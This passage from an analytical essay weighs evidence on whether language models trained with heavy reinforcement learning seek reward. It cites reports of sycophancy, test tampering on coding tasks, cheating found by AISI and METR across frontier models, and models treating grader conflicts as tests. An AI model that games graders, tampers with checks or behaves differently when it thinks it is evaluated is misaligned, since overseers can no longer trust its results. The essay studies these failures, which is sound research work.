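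The new evidence therefore counts against Turner's expectation that reward will be at most a secondary motive, at least for language models after a lot of reinforcement learning. It doesn't refute his account of how training works, and the rising gap is roughly what his own exception would lead us to expect. The evidence also doesn't establish that the models value reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition includes models that please the grader as a means to something else, and a strong response to beliefs about a grader doesn't prove that a model has a single overriding goal.

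Turner also advised researchers to stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise and to concentrate on what training builds inside the model. But if a model seeks reward, the accuracy of that reward matters more than his advice implies. A policy that learns only by trial and error has to produce an overrated output before training can reinforce it, whereas a model that reasons about its grader, whether a test suite or a reward model, could guess where the grader is wrong and exploit the error on its first attempt.

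### What developers publish and what outsiders measure

These reports are selective. OpenAI explained the sycophancy and the goblins after people had noticed them. Willison (2025) called its first post on GPT-4o "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller second one. Companies are less likely to explain faults that users can't see, and they have little reason to write about a reward that worked well. The number of published failures for each kind of reward is therefore a poor guide to which kind fails more often.

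Developers also rarely compare a learned reward with a fixed one. OpenAI did not train another GPT-4o on a written rule, and Anthropic studied cheating on coding tasks, not whether a reward model would have prevented it. The products also differ, since flattery is a natural way to exploit users' ratings in conversation and tampering with tests is a natural way to exploit a check on code. The two failures are therefore weak evidence about which signal would be safer for the same task.

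Outside testers avoid the problem of selective publication. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%.

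*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would be a quick change, because in June the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same set of software tasks.

It isn't clear that cheating generally declines as models become more capable. Rogero lists two studies that found more cheating in more capable models, each with one model family as an exception, and a third that found less. Some of the improvement could also come from models recognising tests. Højmark and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 treat a conflict between grader and user as a test and side with the user. OpenAI found that, after capabilities training, a model's reasoning about oversight was sometimes so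 elaborate that researchers could not easily tell whether it thought it was being evaluated.
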